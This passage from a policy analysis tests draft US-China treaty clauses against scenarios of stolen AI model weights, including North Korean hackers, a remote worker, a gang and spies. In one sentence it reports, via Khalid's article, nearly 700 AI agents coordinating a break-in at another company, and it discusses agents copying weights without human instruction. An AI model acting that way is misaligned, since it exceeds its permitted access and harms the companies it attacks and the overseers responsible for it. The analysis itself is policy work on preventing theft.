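5. Chinese intelligence officers in Shanghai copy a model from an American laboratory.

The duties apply to both governments. If a gang in Florida stole a model from a developer in Hangzhou, the United States would have to give China the same help. None of the clauses sets up a court, so "show" in the table means producing enough evidence to persuade the other government.

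| Theft | Non-state clause | Sanctioned-state clause | Conduct clause | Outsider clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in from Pyongyang | No. The officers have North Korea's authority. | Yes. Both governments must try to prevent it. The US must show that the hackers work for North Korea. | Yes, but China must act only if part of the theft happens on its territory, which the US must show. | Partly. The US must make the laboratory guard its weights. China, if it complains, must show that the US did not. |
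| Remote worker in Shenyang | Disputed. China must act if the worker has no state's authority, which the US must show. | Yes, if the worker acts for North Korea, which the US must show. China must then act. | Yes. China must stop the worker. The US must show copying without permission. | Partly. The US must make the employer guard its weights. China must stop the worker sending them on, once the US shows who has them. |
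| Gang in Guangzhou | Yes. China must stop the theft and the sale. The US must show that the gang has no state's authority. | The sale only. China must prevent it. The US must show that the buyer is North Korea. | Yes, from break-in to sale. China must stop the gang. The US must show copying without permission. | Partly. The US must make the laboratory guard its weights. China must prevent the sale, once the US shows who has them. |
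| Willing Chinese developer | No. The developer consents. | Yes. China must prevent the sale. The US must show that the buyer acts for North Korea. | No. The developer consents. | Yes. China must prevent the sale. The US must show that the weights went abroad or to an unapproved holder. |
| Chinese intelligence service | No. The officers have China's authority. | No. China is not a sanctioned state. | Yes. China must prohibit and stop it. The US must show that the theft is run from China. | The theft itself, no. The US must make the laboratory guard its weights. China, if it complains, must show that the US did not. |

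The outsider clause also applies only to models that the two governments have agreed to cover.

### Surprising results

In the case of the remote worker, American investigators would have to show that the worker had no state's authority under the non-state clause, or was acting for North Korea under the sanctioned-state clause. In the first week they would probably have a forged identity document, some odd login times and a record of a very large file leaving the network, which is not enough to show either. For the conduct clause, they would need only the file record and the developer's word that nobody gave permission.

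Workers like this often have a helper in the victim's country. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to more than eight years in prison for a scheme in which she kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that North Korean workers could control them from abroad. In such a case, the copying may happen on a laptop in Arizona while the worker types in Shenyang. China and the United States would then both have duties under the conduct clause, and American police could seize the laptop without waiting for China to act.

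The conduct and non-state clauses do not cover the willing developer, because they prohibit acts done without the developer's permission and here the developer is the seller. Both clauses would apply if the company were only storing the weights for somebody else, as a cloud provider does.

The sanctioned-state and outsider clauses both cover the sale, but they require different proof if the buyer goes through a front company in Dandong. Under the sanctioned-state clause, Washington has to show that the front acts for North Korea. Under the outsider clause, it only has to show that China never approved the company to hold the weights. But if Chinese officials had approved the front without knowing who was behind it, the sale would not breach the outsider clause.

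For the break-in from Pyongyang, the sanctioned-state clause would require China to take "effective measures" against hackers in another country, because its duty to prevent theft isn't limited to a party's own territory. North Korea connects to the wider internet through the state-owned company China Unicom and, since 2017, through a Russian company as well. China could slow or watch the traffic on its own link. But the hackers could encrypt their traffic or use the Russian link, and China could claim that a stern message to Pyongyang was an effective measure.

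China has a more practical role because of the file's size. Sending one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, so hackers with a slow connection have a reason to move the copy to a fast rented server first. Under the conduct clause, Beijing has to act if that server is in China, but neither party has a duty to shut it down if it is in Singapore, which is not a party.

Under the sanctioned-state clause, China has no clear duty to act during the gang's three-week search for a buyer. The gang is not working for North Korea when it steals the model, so the duty is unclear until Pyongyang becomes the buyer. A lawyer could argue that preventing North Korea from acquiring the weights includes arresting anyone likely to sell them. But Chinese police who found the gang on its second day could reasonably reply that the buyer might not be North Korea at all, but a Russian bank, for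 example.

The outsider clause produces its strangest result when one party spies on another. If China's intelligence service steals a model from a US laboratory, China does not breach the clause, but the United States may have breached it by guarding the laboratory poorly. China could then give the model to a Chinese company, since the clause allows transfers to approved holders on a party's own territory. A drafter should close that gap by allowing such transfers only with the developer's permission.

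Under the conduct clause, Washington would have to show only that the theft was run from China and that Beijing did nothing after being told about it, not that the people in Shanghai were intelligence officers. The clause makes North Korean cases easier to prove, but it would also make it easier for Washington and Beijing to accuse each other.

### Joining the two clauses about status

The simplest combination puts the non-state and sanctioned-state clauses in one agreement. It would cover the remote worker, whether or not North Korea gave the orders, as well as the officers in Pyongyang, the gang and the willing developer. It would leave out only the intelligence services of states other than North Korea, so American and Chinese spies would be implicitly exempt. On paper, this is a very good fit for what the two governments seem to want.

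The combined clauses are harder to apply when nobody knows who the thief is. If a stolen model turned up on a server in Shenyang, China could reply that the server's customer might be a Russian intelligence officer, whom neither clause covers. Washington would have to rule that out before it could demand help. Combining the clauses therefore reduces the argument about status, but a government that wanted to delay could still use what was left.

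### A combined clause built on conduct

The next draft clause starts with a rule about conduct and borrows from the other clauses where that rule falls short. Like the other drafts, it is an illustration that no government has proposed. "Sanctioned State" has the same meaning as in the sanctioned-state clause.

> **Illustrative combined clause.** (1) Each Party shall take effective measures to prevent and stop, in its territory, any person from knowingly copying, acquiring, holding, running or passing on an AI model's unpublished weights without the permission of the developer that holds them. (2) Each Party shall prevent any person in its territory, including a developer, from transferring such weights, directly or indirectly, to a sanctioned State. (3) Each Party shall require developers in its territory to guard such weights to a standard that the Party sets and describes to the other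 Party in general terms. (4) A Party that asks for help under paragraph 1 shall supply evidence of the copying, but need not identify the person or State behind it.

Paragraph 1 covers the remote worker and the gang without requiring the governments to agree on whom they work for. It doesn't mention breaking in or officials, which leaves each government's spies some freedom to operate but would not stop Washington and Beijing from accusing each other of theft. An express exemption for the parties' intelligence services would prevent those accusations, but the two governments would again argue about whom a thief works for.

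Paragraph 2 covers the willing developer, but it brings back the need to identify the buyer and makes part of the agreement depend on the Security Council. Negotiators could avoid both problems by banning all sales of secret weights abroad, as the outsider clause does. That ban would have much greater drawbacks than the sanctions reference, because it would cut off every foreign buyer to block sales to a country that few developers would want as a customer.

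Paragraph 3 is the only part that helps much against a break-in run entirely from Pyongyang. It lets each government set its own security standard, because a joint one would require Washington and Beijing to tell a rival in detail how their laboratories are protected. But a government could set a low standard and still comply.

Under paragraph 4, police could act before the investigation was complete. A log showing that a terabyte of data had moved to an address in Shenyang should be enough to justify a search, and a matching hash could confirm that the police had found the stolen model. But governments could also make speculative requests. China might ask the FBI to search the office of a Chinese dissident group based on a doctored log, so each government would need the right to refuse when the evidence was weak.

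The combined clause still has a large gap, because China has no duty to act if the hackers copy the model directly from California to Pyongyang or store it in a third country. The sanctioned-state clause does impose a duty in both cases, but it is so vague that Washington would probably gain little by insisting on it.

### What each government would have to accept

Washington would have to go beyond its own stated aim to cover an officer of North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. MacCarthy and Schonander quote US Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying in May that the planned protocol was to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". "Get a hold of" is closer to theft than "exploiting", the verb in the Reuters report of the same plan. Bessent's wording fits the gang in Guangzhou quite well, but it leaves out the officer, who works for a state.

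The duty to guard weights would be harder for the United States to accept domestically. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing models, has only voluntary arrangements with the leading developers. The review process in the executive order of June 2026 is voluntary too. Washington would probably need new rules, and perhaps a new law, to "require" a level of security.

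That would not suit the administration's general approach. Bessent told an interviewer in May, "What we don't want to do is stifle innovation" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). At the September summit, Trump resisted curbs on AI while Xi called for safeguards (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). Still, a security rule would be easier to defend than most regulation, because developers already want to protect their most valuable files. If Washington could not accept "require", negotiators could write "encourage", which would make the paragraph politically acceptable but much weaker.

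American police would also have to help Chinese developers, which is a small concession because few of them have secret weights to lose.

Beijing would have to let its police act against North Koreans without first deciding who they were. Paragraph 4 makes this a little easier, because neither government would have to name North Korea. Xi's proposal in September to guard against "misuse or malicious use" also fits a rule about acts. But China's official descriptions of the dialogue have been much more general. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun says the dialogue is meant to promote AI's development and improve its governance, and does not mention theft.

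The sanctions reference in paragraph 2 could be the most awkward part for China because it identifies North Korea by the Security Council's order to abandon its nuclear weapons. China voted for that order but no longer likes to mention it. If China signed paragraph 2, North Korea could read the signature as a new endorsement of the order.

China could avoid this by using its own export control law to ban sending unpublished weights to North Korea. That would cover the willing developer, so the joint text would not need paragraph 2. But China could withdraw the ban without asking Washington.

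Beijing might want something in return for its help. In their proposal *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) write that Americans worry Beijing will seek concessions for joining such a channel, as it has with earlier arrangements. Looser limits on AI chips would be an obvious request. The September talks left those limits out, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Washington is unlikely to loosen them in exchange for help with thefts that may never happen.

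### The case for no binding text

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander think the talks should produce no agreement of this kind. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without a treaty "or even shared norms". The industry analyst Paul Triolo has proposed that the two governments define red lines on several subjects, including model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this because they think it is more than the next phase of talks can achieve, though red lines might come later, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

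Their model is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it sensible anyway, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

This approach suits weight security quite well, since developers want to keep hackers out anyway. American and Chinese experts could compare ways to spot remote workers with false identities, which would help employers in both countries and reveal little about how either country protects its best models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. An informal exchange also doesn't require Beijing to classify North Korea, and a spying scandal could not put either government in breach.

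It would do much less after a theft. If the remote worker in Shenyang had copied a model, an exchange of good practice would not entitle Washington to demand help from the Chinese police. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two sides might promise to contact each other about urgent developments, but that promise would not require the police to search the worker's flat. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), an opinion article by Imran Khalid, calls for common rules instead. But a binding duty would not be worth much more than a voluntary one if the Chinese police ignored it.

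The informal approach is also closer to what the two governments have done. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Asia Society expects the talks to lead, over at least one or two years, to a flexible set of technical and political channels rather than a single treaty. It argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to judge frontier models and the authority to act on its judgment. This matters particularly for the outsider clause, because someone would have to negotiate the joint security standard and decide which models it covers.

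### What a shared definition could do without a treaty

Experts on both sides could still agree on a definition of weight theft. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a summary of another IAPS report, put shared definitions first among the four jobs of a standing dialogue. They cite as a precedent the maritime safety talks that the two countries' militaries have held since 1998. Triolo also expected the two sides to use the AI talks to seek agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

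The wording would affect which thefts officials could report. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts about incidents, not for deciding who was responsible. It would cover "third-party theft", while other mechanisms would handle clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state. The channel would clearly cover the gang's theft. It would exclude espionage by either party, at least once the victim had attributed it. North Korea is harder to place because it is both a third party and a state. If an American official reported the break-in from Pyongyang as a North Korean attack, the Chinese official could reply that it belonged in another channel.

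A definition based on the act would avoid that reply. The two governments could agree to notify each other when someone copies a frontier model's unpublished weights without the developer's permission. A standard form could list the time of copying, the file's hash, the copy's last known location and the model's most dangerous capabilities. It would have no field for the culprit's name, so officials could send it on the first day.

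The definition should also cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They give the example of stolen weights that spread around the world, but a single copy stored on a North Korean server might not qualify, and by the time it did, there could be many more copies.

Wording based on the act would work even when the thief is not a person. Khalid's article begins with nearly 700 of OpenAI's own agents coordinating a break-in at another company. If agents like these copied a model's weights, investigators might spend weeks working out whether any human had told them to. An official could still report the copying immediately under this wording, whereas a form for "non-state actors" would require deciding whether an AI agent is an "individual or entity".

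Experts could also use the definition when they discuss what developers should do. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, argues that the China-US AI dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Those duties could include protecting weights from theft, though this one should start long before release, because a model is worth stealing as soon as training ends.

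None of this would oblige either government to answer. Karson and Koh recall that China did not answer American calls on the Beijing hotline after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. They recommend civilian agencies and regular contact outside emergencies, partly to make both sides more likely to keep using the new channel when relations are bad. Officials who had already exchanged a few routine notices would also know whom to call about a stolen model.
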